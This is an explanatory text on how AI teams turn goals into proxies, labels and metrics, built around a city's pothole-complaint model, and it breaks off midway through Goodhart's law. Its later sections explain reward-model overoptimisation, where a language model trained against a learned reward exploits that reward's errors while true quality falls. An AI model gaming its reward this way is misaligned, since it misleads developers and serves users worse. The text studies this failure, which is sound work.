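# Measurement and operationalisation in data-driven AI: turning a design goal into collected data and metrics

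## From a product goal to data and a metric: the steps and the terms

Operationalisation means choosing an observable procedure or quantity to stand for something that nobody can observe directly. Psychologists use test scores to stand for intelligence, and sociologists use income or occupation to stand for social position. Teams that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems from data have to make the same kind of choice, because a program that learns from examples needs its goal expressed in numbers. A hospital may want to find the patients who need more care, and a software company may want an assistant that gives helpful answers, but no database has a column for need or helpfulness. The team has to choose an existing column as a substitute or create a new one.

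The team then fits its model to that column and, in most projects, also evaluates the model against it. A poor choice of column can therefore go uncorrected despite careful engineering afterwards.

### The steps, from a goal to a decision

Suppose a city wants to repair the roads that endanger people most. This goal is too vague to compute with. It leaves open whether to count danger to cyclists and people in wheelchairs as well as drivers, and whether ten twisted ankles weigh as much as one fatal crash. The council might settle on the number of serious injuries that each street's surface would cause over the next year if nobody repaired it. This quantity is the construct, the thing one wants to know or improve but cannot observe directly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives socioeconomic status, teacher effectiveness and a defendant's risk of reoffending as other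 examples. People can only infer constructs from what they can record, and every such inference rests on assumptions about how the record relates to the construct.

The city has no forecast of injuries, so it uses complaints as a proxy, an observable quantity that takes the place of the construct. Complaints arrive every day and cost little to gather, and a street with a deep hole presumably attracts more of them than a smooth one. Google's *Datasets*, a lesson for machine-learning developers, gives another example, in which a subscription to a bicycle magazine stands in for owning a bicycle. Some proxies are close enough to be useful. Google rates a recent bicycle purchase as a fairly good sign of ownership, though people sometimes buy bicycles as gifts.

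A model cannot predict "complaints" until the city specifies which complaints, about which stretch of road, and in what period. The city chooses a yes-or-no question for each block: will at least one resident complain about the road surface in the next thirty days? The answer is the target variable, the quantity a predictive model learns to predict. Choices at this step can look clerical but still matter a good deal. Passi and Barocas point out in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) that an employer who wants to find "good" employees might settle for predicting sales figures because those are easier to monitor. Another employer might choose to predict who will rarely be late. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that this choice would disadvantage people with an immigrant background if they live, on average, further from work, even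 where they outperform their colleagues in other respects.

The next step is the data collection plan, which sets who or what supplies the examples, how many, and over what period. The city releases a phone app for complaints and runs it for two years. The city also stores the facts the model may use for every block and month, such as asphalt age, traffic, rainfall and street photographs. A plan should name the intended population, the people, cases or conditions the system should serve. Here that is every block the city maintains. In aviation and driving, engineers also write down an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a system should work. If the city photographed its streets from garbage trucks, the domain might be paved roads in daylight without snow.

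The result is a table where each row holds facts about a block and the right answer, "complaint" or "no complaint". These answers are called labels, and training on labelled examples is called supervised learning. The model's first guesses are poor. For each row, the program compares the guess with the label. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines the difference as the loss. The program then changes the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the total loss, and repeats this many times. The training objective is the function whose value training raises or lowers, in this case the total loss.

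Some tasks have no column of right answers. If the city wants a language model to write replies to residents' complaints, it can ask people to rate the replies from one to five. Reinforcement learning suits such tasks. The model produces an output and receives a number for it, called the reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. Since people can't rate millions of replies, developers commonly train a second model on a smaller set of human ratings and use its predicted ratings as the reward. If the construct is helpfulness, the human rating is a proxy for it, and the predicted rating is a proxy for the human rating.

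The city wants to know how well its complaint model does on blocks it wasn't trained on, so it splits the table before training. The model learns from the larger part, the training set. After training, the city compares the model's predictions with the labels in the rest, the test set. This comparison yields a metric, a number that people use to judge whether a system does well. The metric could be the share of test blocks that the model gets right, or the number of complaints among the two hundred blocks at the top of its list. It is often a different function from the training objective.

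In the last step, somebody acts on the predictions. Every Monday the model ranks the blocks, and the road department sends crews to the top twenty. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) treats introducing such a system as a policy change whose effect depends on how staff use it. It cites a large pilot study in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that suggested programmes for jobseekers. Decisions also change the next round of data. If crews resurface a dangerous block in May, it will probably draw no complaints in June.

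### Three places where the example goes wrong

Complaint counts are an imperfect measure of danger. A rattling manhole cover outside a bedroom window may draw twenty complaints and never hurt anyone, while a dip at a fast junction may throw a cyclist every year and go unreported. This is the proxy gap, or what Liu and colleagues call a "proxy-construct mismatch". Boston once ran an app that used the sensors in drivers' phones to record jolts, which are also only a proxy for injuries. According to the City of Boston's *Street Bump* page, residents most often reported potholes, but sunken manhole covers caused bumps four times as often. Data-Smart City Solutions' *When Residents and Algorithms See Different Problems* matched a sample of 1,000 resident reports from one Boston neighbourhood against pavement defects found by a scanning vehicle. Only 79 reports lay within 50 metres of a defect.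 That figure probably overstates the disagreement, since the scan caught a single moment and the reports went back fourteen years, long enough for the city to have repaired many of the holes.

Two terms describe how good a measure is. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement of the same thing gives the same result. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a measure as a measure of the construct, and it has its own set of tests. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a critique of language models as graders, links random error to reliability and systematic error to validity. For example, repeated ruler measurements of a person's height vary slightly, but their average approaches the true value. Jacobs and Wallach contrast this with the heights people give on dating websites. Both men and women overstate their height there, men by more, and averaging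 does not remove that error. A ranking of streets by complaints could likewise have the same streets at the top every month and still be a poor measure of danger.

Even if every complaint did mark a dangerous block, the model could still learn to predict complaints from the wrong cues. Suppose inspectors spray paint around a pothole after a complaint, and the city photographs the streets after their visits. Paint then correlates almost perfectly with the label, and a model that relies on it reaches a very low loss. Nothing in the training objective favours broken asphalt over paint as the basis for a prediction. On a street where nobody has complained yet, there is no paint, so the model misses the pothole.

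Household income is a less contrived cue. *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) combined 9.6 million resident reports in New York City with about a million government inspections. Among neighbourhoods that inspectors found to be in the same condition, those with higher incomes, more graduates, older residents and a larger white population reported problems at higher rates. A complaint model with census data among its inputs could lower its loss by using income, and the city would then send crews partly according to residents' income.

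The third gap concerns the population, because streets whose residents lack the app do not appear among the complaints. When Boston relaunched its reporting app in 2015, requests from the same neighbourhood rose by 234.5 per cent, against 82.3 per cent across the city. Data-Smart City Solutions attributes the difference to residents who were younger, better educated and more at ease with technology. If the city builds its table from the complaints, streets without app users are missing, but if it starts from the street map, each of them gets the label "no complaint" and looks safe. The second table has label bias, which is error in the target variable that differs systematically between groups or cases.

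In a real example from Kansas City, Missouri, Kontokosta and Hong (2020), in *Bias in smart city governance*, estimated how many street complaints each neighbourhood should produce, given its pavement scores, street length and number of properties, and compared this with the actual number. Neighbourhoods that reported less than expected had an average pavement score of 48 out of 100 (a table in the same paper has 43), against 68 in those that reported more. Their median income was about $36,000, against $77,000. Part of the pavement difference comes from the method, because a bad score raises the expected count and so makes a neighbourhood more likely to be classed as under-reporting. The income difference is more informative because income was not in the formula.

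Coverage is the extent to which every relevant part of the intended population has enough examples in the data. Representativeness is the extent to which those parts appear in the data in the same proportions as in the population. If a city has 10,000 blocks, 100 of them on steep hills, a random sample of 1,000 blocks would include about ten hill blocks. The sample would be representative, but ten examples would probably be too few to learn anything about hills. If the city deliberately included all 100 hill blocks, coverage would improve, but hill blocks would be overrepresented.

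Each of the three faults needs its own fix. Giving every resident a free phone would bring in data from the streets that are missing it, but wouldn't solve the problem with the paint. If better photographs solved that problem, the city's predictions would be sound, but they would still be predictions of the wrong thing.

### Why the test set does not reveal a wrong proxy

It might seem that a bad proxy would show up when the city tests its model. It does not, and the reason is visible in the formula for the score. Write $x_i$ for the facts about block $i$, $c_i$ for whether it drew a complaint, $d_i$ for whether it is dangerous, and $f(x_i)$ for the model's prediction. The share of $n$ test blocks that the model gets right is

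$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = c_i],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Danger, $d_i$, appears nowhere in it. One could change every $d_i$ in the city and the score would stay as it was.

Suppose the test set has 1,000 blocks, of which 100 drew complaints and 100 are dangerous, and only 30 are both. A model that predicts complaints perfectly scores 100 per cent, and crews who follow it reach 30 of the 100 dangerous blocks. A second model identifies exactly the dangerous blocks, but its output differs from the labels on 140 blocks (70 dangerous ones without a complaint and 70 harmless ones with one), so it scores 86 per cent. A third model that predicts "no complaint" for every block scores 90 per cent. The test therefore ranks the model the city wants below one that flags no blocks at all, and a larger test set drawn and labelled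 in the same way would give the same ranking.

Passi and Barocas, discussing arrests as a stand-in for crime, point out that if the same process mislabels the training data and the test data, the metric measures how well the model predicts the label and doesn't reveal its mistakes about the true outcome. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) adds that even a team that knows it is scoring against a proxy has no obvious standard for what counts as good enough.

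The solution is a second source of information that does not depend on complaints. The city could send inspectors to a few hundred randomly chosen blocks, or match its list against hospital records. In New York, Balachandar and colleagues excluded inspections that a complaint had probably triggered and used the rest as their standard. Predictions from a model trained on both reports and inspections correlated with the inspection ratings 5.3 times as strongly as predictions from a model trained on reports alone. But an inspector's rating describes the state of a street, and someone still has to show that it is associated with injuries.

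### Where the vocabulary comes from

The word "operational" in this sense goes back to Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who produced pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, so he had to work out what "pressure" meant when no instrument could measure it. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) he wrote that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". His main example was length, which we measure with a ruler for a table and by timing light for the distance to the moon. Bridgman held that these were strictly two concepts, which could share a name only because the two procedures agree wherever both apply. The idea became very influential in psychology, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) reports that philosophers and psychologists now commonly regard it as extreme and outmoded.

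In the road example, Bridgman's strict reading makes danger measured by complaints and danger measured by injuries different concepts, so the first cannot be a bad measure of the second. Present usage still requires a stated procedure but no longer treats it as the concept's whole meaning, which is what allows a proxy to be wrong. Jacobs and Wallach think that computing researchers still tend to treat a concept and its measurement procedure as the same thing, and that this makes mismatches between them hard to anticipate.

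The other ancestor is an industrial procedure for data mining, the search for useful patterns in large stores of business records. DaimlerChrysler (then Daimler-Benz), SPSS and NCR began work on this common procedure in late 1996 and called it the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining, or CRISP-DM. Chapman, Clinton and colleagues (2000), in *CRISP-DM 1.0*, divide a project into business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, and expect teams to move back and forth between these phases. In the business understanding phase, the team turns a business goal ("Increase catalog sales to existing customers") into a data mining goal, such as predicting how many widgets a customer will buy from three years of purchases, demographic facts and the price. Teams that neglect this work risk "producing the right answers to the wrong questions".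 The guide also separates accuracy on a test set, which belongs to modelling, from the later evaluation phase, where the team asks whether the model meets the business objectives. Our invented city could have asked about injuries in that later phase. Passi and Barocas object that the guide leaves the conversion from business goal to data mining goal "underspecified in the extreme". The complaint is fair, because the guide has a good example but very little on how to choose between two candidate targets.

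### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical argument can prove that a gap must open under stated assumptions, for instance that some districts report less than others, but it takes observation to establish whether a particular city meets those assumptions. Interviews and workplace studies show how people arrive at a proxy and what reasons they give. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and Chancellor (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare. That is enough to describe ways of working, but too few to determine how common each one is or whether the resulting models did any harm.

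Cases from deployed systems can show that a proxy diverged from a goal in practice, and by how much, if someone had a second measurement to compare. They can't show how often this happens, since most systems never get that comparison. In a controlled experiment, researchers can identify a cause by changing the rating rule, holding everything else fixed, and seeing what the model does differently, usually in a simpler setting than a working product. Reviews of benchmarks, the shared test sets on which developers compare models, can count how many define what they measure and offer evidence for it. A benchmark without such evidence may still be sound, but nobody can know. Dataset audits compare the data with an outside reference, such as a census or a street map, to find who or what is missing. Testing whether the model does worse on the missing part requires labelled examples from that part,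 such as the streets that the app never reached.

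## Theory: how to judge whether a measure captures a concept

If a city ranks its streets by complaints, one resident may object that complaints miss the worst potholes, which more inspections could address. Another may object that the city defines danger too narrowly, because it counts only injuries and so leaves out a kerb that a wheelchair user cannot get over. More inspections would not resolve this second objection, because it is about the definition of danger.

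### Four levels between a concept and a number

Adcock and Collier's *Measurement Validity* (2001) gave political scientists a four-level framework for separating such disputes, and AI researchers have since adopted it. The background concept is everything people mean by a word such as "danger". The systematised concept is one explicit definition, such as the serious injuries a street's surface would cause in a year. The measuring instrument is the procedure that produces numbers, such as a complaint form and a rule for counting. The measurements are the numbers themselves.

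*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) names the steps that connect these levels. Systematisation turns the background concept into an explicit definition. Some papers, including *Neither Valid nor Reliable*, call this step conceptualisation. Operationalisation turns the definition into an instrument, and application of the instrument to data produces measurements. *Position* adds interrogation, in which people check the instrument and its measurements before anyone relies on them.

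Their worked example tests how much a language model's output demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demeaning". To systematise it, a team might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then list turns of phrase that researchers associate with demeaning text, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The quantity of interest is the number of times these phrases occur. To operationalise it, the team decides who will count them (sociolinguists, members of the groups or paid crowdworkers) and writes guidelines for the counters, who apply them to a sample of outputs to produce the measurements.

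A disabled reader could object to the definition because its list omits calling disabled people "inspirational", and she would not need to read any code to do so. An auditor might instead find a fault in the instrument, such as a bug that drops one phrase from the total. Wallach and colleagues complain that AI developers often go straight from the background concept to an instrument. This leaves the reader no explicit definition to object to, and it leaves annotators to supply their own. Benchmarks have a related weakness. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a score describes performance on one dataset, and that any wider claim needs further assumptions.

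### A measurement model, with numbers

A measurement model states in an equation how the construct relates to what somebody recorded. Jacobs and Wallach use socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, with income as the proxy. Write $s$ for a person's status, $i$ for their actual income and $\hat{\imath}$ for the income on record. Then

$$i = s + \eta, \qquad \hat{\imath} = i + \varepsilon,$$

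where $\eta$ is the amount by which income departs from status and $\varepsilon$ is the error in recording income. The simplest model sets both to zero and treats recorded income as status. A looser one lets $\eta$ vary at random around zero with a fixed spread.

Errors can enter at either point. Jacobs and Wallach recount a Human Rights Watch finding that Universal Credit, a British benefit, added up a claimant's wages over a rolling month. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and so receive less benefit. The $\varepsilon$ here is large whether or not income is a good proxy for status.

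For $\eta$, Jacobs and Wallach mention an artist with a low income and a lot of wealth. Suppose the artist and a barista each earn £20,000, and the records are perfect. The artist also owns £1 million in investments, while the barista owns nothing. Suppose further that status should count 4 per cent of a person's wealth as if it were yearly income. In thousands of pounds, the equations become

$$\text{artist: } 20 = 60 - 40 + 0, \qquad \text{barista: } 20 = 20 + 0 + 0.$$

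Both people score 20 on income, although their status on this definition is 60 and 20. Checking the payslips again would not help, because the missing 40 lies in $\eta$. An analyst who had assumed that $\eta$ was random, with a standard deviation of 5, would have to treat the artist's error as a chance deviation of eight standard deviations, when in fact the error grows systematically with wealth.

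The 4 per cent is also an assumption, and another analyst might want to include education. The US National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics has a measure that covers income, wealth, education, occupation and family size. Writing the model down lets people see which of these an analyst left out.

### Reliability and seven kinds of evidence for validity

Classical test theory, the oldest statistical account of testing, splits an observed score $X$ into a true score $T$ and an error $E$. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the usual formula for reliability,

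$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2},$$

the share of the variance in scores that comes from true scores. If true scores have a variance of 80 and errors add 20, reliability is 0.8. To test it, a team can measure the same people twice, over a period in which the construct should not have changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, whom a statistical model rated from his pupils' test results. He scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

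"True score" is a misleading name, because $T$ is only the average score a person would get over many repetitions of the measurement. $T$ is 20 for both the artist and the barista. Recorded income could have a reliability of 1 and still give the artist the wrong status.

Validity therefore needs other evidence, and Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven kinds. The table applies each to the city's complaint score.

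| Evidence | Question | A test the city could run |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Show road inspectors the top twenty blocks and ask which ones surprise them. |
| Content validity | Does the measure include all the relevant parts of the construct, and only those? | List the ways a road surface injures people, and mark those that the complaint form has no option for. |
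| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Compare the scores with inspectors' ratings of randomly chosen blocks. |
| Discriminant validity | Does it follow some other construct more closely than it should? | Among blocks with the same inspection rating, check whether richer ones score higher. |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not part of the measure? | Check whether this year's scores predict next year's claims for damaged wheels. |
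| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what people already know about the construct? | Frost breaks up asphalt, so check whether scores rise after a hard winter. |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people act on it? | After a year of repairs, check which neighbourhoods gained and whether injuries fell. |

These tests differ a good deal in strength. Income easily passes the face validity test because it ranks chief executives above baristas, but it still misplaces the artist. Convergent evidence can mislead when two measures share a fault. COMPAS, a score that American courts use for the risk of reoffending, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It would probably agree with other scores built on arrests, but all of them would miss crimes that led to no arrest.

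Accuracy on a test set does not count as predictive validity, because the test labels are also complaints. The distinction between predictive and hypothesis validity is not sharp, as Jacobs and Wallach acknowledge, and some traditions treat the two as one.

Consequential validity differs from the other kinds of evidence because it concerns the effects of using a measure. If a builder sets the height of a kitchen counter by the standing height of someone who uses a wheelchair, the counter will be too high however exact the measurement was. One could blame the builder rather than the measurement, but Samuel Messick, the psychologist who introduced this kind of evidence, held that consequences are part of validity itself. On either view, the evidence supports a measure for a particular use, so a team with a new use has to check the measure again.

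### Messick's two threats

Messick also named two general ways a measure can fail, which Peh and colleagues summarise. Construct under-representation means that the measure leaves out part of the construct, as income leaves out wealth. Construct-irrelevant variance means that scores depend on something else, as the Universal Credit figure depended on the date of payday. Fixing one problem can cause the other: adding car ownership to capture wealth also makes scores depend on whether a person lives in the countryside and needs a car.

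Peh and colleagues have a new case of irrelevant variance, from job tests that let candidates use an AI assistant. A candidate who lacks the skill can paste in the question and send back the reply. Let $c$ be the probability that the assistant alone passes a question, and $F$ the probability that the candidate would pass it through skill. The chance of a pass is then

$$P = c + (1-c)F.$$

If $c$ is 0.6 and $F$ is 0.5, the candidate passes 80 per cent of the time. Peh and colleagues show that when the assistant is available, a question gives only $1 - c/P$ times as much information about the candidate, here a quarter. An examiner would therefore need four such questions to learn as much as from one the assistant could not answer. Peh and colleagues recommend estimating $c$ before using a question. In grading tests of an exam designed along these lines, one plain copier in 155 reached the passing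 standard.

### Cronbach and Meehl's network

Nearly all of these tests need some prior claim about how the construct relates to other things. For example, we can use frost to test a measure of road danger only if frost really does damage roads. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl called the set of such claims a nomological network. Traits such as intelligence have no single observable criterion to compare a test against, so they proposed judging a test by what it correlates with, what it stays distinct from, and how stable it is across settings.

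The economists Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, liken this to narrowing down a list of suspects, in that no single requirement settles the matter but each can rule out some candidates. (Their own term is partial identification.) Their lecture *Construct Validity* (2026) puts the requirements into symbols. A candidate measure $m$ stays on the list if

$$\text{Corr}(m, Z) \ge c, \qquad |\text{Corr}(m, W)| \le d, \qquad \frac{\bar m_1 - \bar m_0}{\sigma_m} \ge \delta,$$

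where $Z$ is something the construct should go with, $W$ is something it should be distinct from, and $\bar m_1$ and $\bar m_0$ are the averages for two groups that ought to differ. The thresholds $c$, $d$ and $\delta$ come from the researcher.

Their running example is uncertainty about economic policy, as newspapers express it. One researcher counts articles that contain certain keywords, another asks a language model about each article, and a third looks only at federal policy. Suppose theory implies that a measure should correlate at 0.4 or more with disagreement among forecasters, correlate at no more than 0.3 with the volume of crime news, and be half a standard deviation higher before close elections. If the keyword count correlates at 0.38 with crime news, it is excluded. Suppose the other two measures meet all three conditions, and uncertainty appears to cut investment by 5 per cent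 on one and 2 per cent on the other. The reported result is then a range of 2 to 5 per cent, before allowing for sampling error.

Raising the crime-news threshold to 0.4 would allow the keyword count to pass, so Dell and Rambachan recommend publishing the margin by which each candidate passes or fails. The comparison measures need validating too, but validation has to stop somewhere. Dell and Rambachan prefer a few well-measured requirements to many doubtful ones. A failed requirement may mean that the measure is bad, or that forecasters disagree for reasons that have little to do with policy.

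### Mussgnug's two arguments

In 2015 Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues published a model that used phone records to "predict poverty" in Rwanda. The philosopher Mussgnug notes in *AI Operationalism* that the model predicted a wealth index, which the researchers built by telephoning about 900 subscribers and asking about their possessions and household circumstances. District averages of the model's output correlated at 0.916 with an official household survey, but the 2015 article did not discuss how well such an index captures poverty in Rwanda.

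Mussgnug argued earlier that "predict" is the wrong word for what these models do. The aim was to find out how poor people were at the time, which is measurement rather than forecasting. By calling it prediction, developers take on the easier job of reproducing an index and leave others to ask whether the index is a good measure of poverty. He would prefer to call such models measuring instruments. Similarly, a watchmaker sets a watch by an atomic clock, but the owner uses it to measure time, not to predict what the atomic clock would show.

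An obvious reply is that other people can validate the index separately. Mussgnug answers that two good links need not make a good chain, and the arithmetic of correlation supports him. If a model's output $m$ correlates with an index $x$, and the index correlates with poverty $p$, the most one can guarantee is

$$r_{mp} \ge r_{mx}\,r_{xp} - \sqrt{(1-r_{mx}^2)(1-r_{xp}^2)}.$$

With correlations of 0.8 and 0.6, the guaranteed minimum is zero. Raising the 0.8 to 0.916 increases the minimum only to 0.23. These are worst cases, in which the model's errors correlate with poverty as unfavourably as possible. But errors do sometimes correlate with poverty. Mussgnug cites research in which models trained on this type of wealth index systematically underestimated extreme poverty, the kind that matters most for aid.

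In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) trained two linear models to infer air temperature from different, overlapping sets of chemical sensors. The models had similar errors on later data, similar calibration and similar robustness to noise, but the gap between their readings changed systematically with the temperature. Similar standard scores therefore did not show that the models were interchangeable as thermometers. However, the gap stayed well under one degree, a difference that would matter to few users, and she gave the models different sensors on purpose.

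The argument about errors is sound, but the argument about vocabulary is weaker, because a team can run or skip the tests in the table whether it says "measure" or "predict". Some predictions are also forecasts, such as whether a block will draw a complaint within thirty days. That forecast becomes a measurement only when the city uses it to judge how dangerous the block is.

Jacobs and Wallach attribute the habit of equating a concept with its measure to computer science's lack of a measurement tradition. Mussgnug's second argument is that the habit also benefits researchers. The wealth index is convenient because surveys make it freely available and phone or satellite data predict it well. But development agencies seldom use it, and it changes too slowly for the frequent updates that such models are meant to provide, since a family does not sell its television as soon as its income drops.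 A paper that "predicts poverty" sounds more relevant to policy than one that predicts television ownership.

He gives two reasons for believing this. First, researchers blur concept and measure more often when they predict the convenient index than when they predict established poverty measures. Second, ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, because an author who knew nothing about poverty research could still write "we predict the wealth index".

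Neither reason is conclusive. The pattern rests on examples rather than a systematic count of papers, and careful researchers may both choose better measures and write more carefully. Authors may also write "poverty" because earlier papers did, even if they know the difference and have no strategic motive. Mussgnug does not allege deliberate planning, and he accepts that carelessness plays a part. His claim about the effect is easier to defend than his claim about the cause, because a reader of the title would think that the model measures poverty whatever the authors intended.

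### The case for stipulating a definition

A researcher could avoid all this by declaring that the word means whatever the instrument measures. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that intelligence is what the tests test. Mussgnug has some sympathy for a modest version of this approach, drawing on the historian Uljana Feest. Feest argues that early experimental psychologists used such definitions as temporary working rules, because they needed an agreed way to identify a phenomenon before they could learn enough to define it better. Such a definition also tells readers exactly what the researcher measured. Unlike most papers, one machine-learning paper that Mussgnug discusses states that it uses "poverty" to refer to a particular international index.

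As with Bridgman's strict reading, the drawback is that anyone who says the index misses something about poverty is talking about a different concept. Dell and Rambachan object to a modern version, in which a researcher defines a concept as the output of one language model with one prompt. Two researchers with different prompts would then be studying different things, and researchers would have to ask with each new model whether to redo every earlier finding.

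Stipulating a definition seems harmless as long as the conclusions are only about the term as defined. The city may define a "complaint-prone block" however it likes and predict which blocks will meet that definition. But once it sends crews to those blocks in the name of safety, it is assuming that they are dangerous in the ordinary sense, and it should give residents some evidence that complaint-prone blocks tend to be more dangerous.

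### When candidate measures cost almost nothing

Economists who wanted to study property rights used to rely on whatever index existed, such as a rating of the risk that a government would seize foreign assets. Dell and Rambachan argue that AI has changed the problem from finding a usable measure to choosing among many. A researcher can have a language model draft a dozen rubrics for policy uncertainty, each with a different definition of what counts, and apply them all to a large newspaper archive.

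This makes it easier to search for a convenient answer. Dell and Rambachan cite Baumann and colleagues, who repeated annotation tasks from 21 published studies and found that a handful of prompt rewordings could make virtually any hypothesis look statistically significant. Agreement between several language models is weak evidence that they are right, because developers train them on overlapping text and their errors tend to coincide, as the errors of different scores built on arrest data would.

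A model that drafts a rubric can also help validate the measure. It can measure the related quantities in the nomological network, which used to be expensive, and find borderline cases that show where a definition is vague. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) describes how AI can help turn a broad concept into a written specification that people can examine and contest. Researchers can separately test whether a model applies the chosen rubric correctly by comparing its labels with careful labels on a random sample of documents.

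Dell and Rambachan leave it to people to decide which definition answers the research question, because the decision takes theory and knowledge of the subject. That reason may not last, since language models may come to know the subject better than the researcher does. A stronger reason is that the right definition depends on what the study is for. For example, a researcher can't determine from a newspaper archive whether a study of policy uncertainty should include city councils.

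Their lecture also warns that a measure valid as a description may stop being valid once decisions depend on it, because people adjust their behaviour. Jacobs and Wallach report that when school districts began to judge teachers by pupils' test scores, teachers began teaching to the test. The scores then reflected test preparation as well as teaching, even where the formula stayed the same.

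## Theory: why a model trained on a proxy departs from the goal

### Selection on a noisy score

The city sends crews only to the twenty blocks with the highest complaint scores, where the scores tend to overestimate danger most. This is true even if the scores correlate with danger at 0.7 across all blocks, which many teams would consider good.

Write $V$ for a block's true danger, $\varepsilon$ for the error, and $U = V + \varepsilon$ for the score. If $V$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, then

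$$E[V \mid U = u] = u \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(V)}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

When danger and error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a block that scores 3 has an average danger of 1.5, and error accounts for the other 1.5. Some blocks reach the top because they are dangerous, others because their residents complain a lot, and most for both reasons. The average gap between score and danger grows with the score, from 0.5 at a score of 1 to 3 at a score of 6.

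A team that knows the two variances can correct for this, which can change the ranking. If extra inspections cut the error variance for one block to a quarter of $\text{Var}(V)$, a score of 2 there gives an estimate of 1.6 for $V$, which is higher than the estimate for a score of 3 elsewhere. *Embedded Agency* (2019) accordingly treats this as the easiest version of the problem to beat. The city can use the correction to decide how much to discount a score, but not to find out which of two equally noisy blocks is the dangerous one.

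With equal variances, the correlation between score and danger is 0.71 over all blocks but only about 0.30 within the top 1 per cent. The score is therefore a poor guide for choosing among the top blocks, although higher scores still mean more danger on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) prove the formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and note that, under its assumptions, the expected true value never falls as the proxy rises. If it does fall, one of the assumptions must be wrong.

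### Heavy-tailed and dependent errors

The normal distribution is one of those assumptions. Under it, a score of 10 probably consists of a danger near 5 and an error near 5, because one value of 10 is far rarer than two values of 5. A heavy-tailed distribution is one whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is heavy-tailed and danger is not, a very high score is most likely due to a huge error. Suppose danger is normal with variance 1 and the density of large errors falls as $1/x^4$. The expected danger at a high score $u$ is then about $4/u$, or 0.4 at a score of 10, 0.2 at 20 and 0.1 at 40. With normal errors of equal variance, it would be 5, 10 and 20.

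Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the cases above a threshold returns to the population average as the threshold rises, so extremely strict selection does no better than picking at random. If the error's tail is light enough and the true value has no upper limit, that average grows without bound.

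*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) offers a rough rule for how selective a team can safely be when a measure's errors are heavy-tailed. With a correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal, selecting fewer than the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures suit a goal with a bounded range. In an example where the goal was also heavy-tailed, selection became harmful only at about the top one in four million cases, whereas the rule would have put the limit at one in 256. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the measure works very well for the top-scoring cases.

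The same mathematics applies to language models. Developers who train a model on predicted ratings usually penalise it for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each output. Suppose the original model has a probability of $10^{-18}$ of producing an output with a reward above one million, as it might if the chance of a reward above $x$ fell as $1/x^3$. Raising that probability to one in 10,000 adds at least 100 to the average reward, but the divergence is only about 0.003. The probabilities of other outputs barely change, so users get no better answers. Kwa and colleagues also sampled scores from two open reward models and found them consistent with light tails, so this result may not apply to current systems.

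Independence is the other assumption. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let normal errors have a covariance $c$ with the goal, and the fraction in the formula becomes

$$\frac{\text{Var}(V) + c}{\text{Var}(V) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon) + 2c}.$$

They concentrate on goals that vary more than the error, which keeps the fraction positive. Otherwise it can be negative. For example, if danger has variance 1, the error has variance 4, and $c$ is $-1.5$ because people seldom complain where the most dangerous blocks are, the fraction is $-0.25$. A block that scores 4 is then one point safer than the average block, even without a heavy tail.

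### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its best-known form, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that this adage covers.

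Regressional Goodhart is the shortfall in the first formula. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets players who are worse than their height would suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable, because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its error.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches cases unlike those in which anyone observed the relationship between proxy and goal. A wind gauge that reads too low above its design speed may predict damage well in all but the worst storms. In the road example, a block with 300 complaints in a month probably has an organised campaign rather than a very deep hole. When Gao and colleagues optimised language models against a learned reward, the true score rose and then fell, and they attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart.

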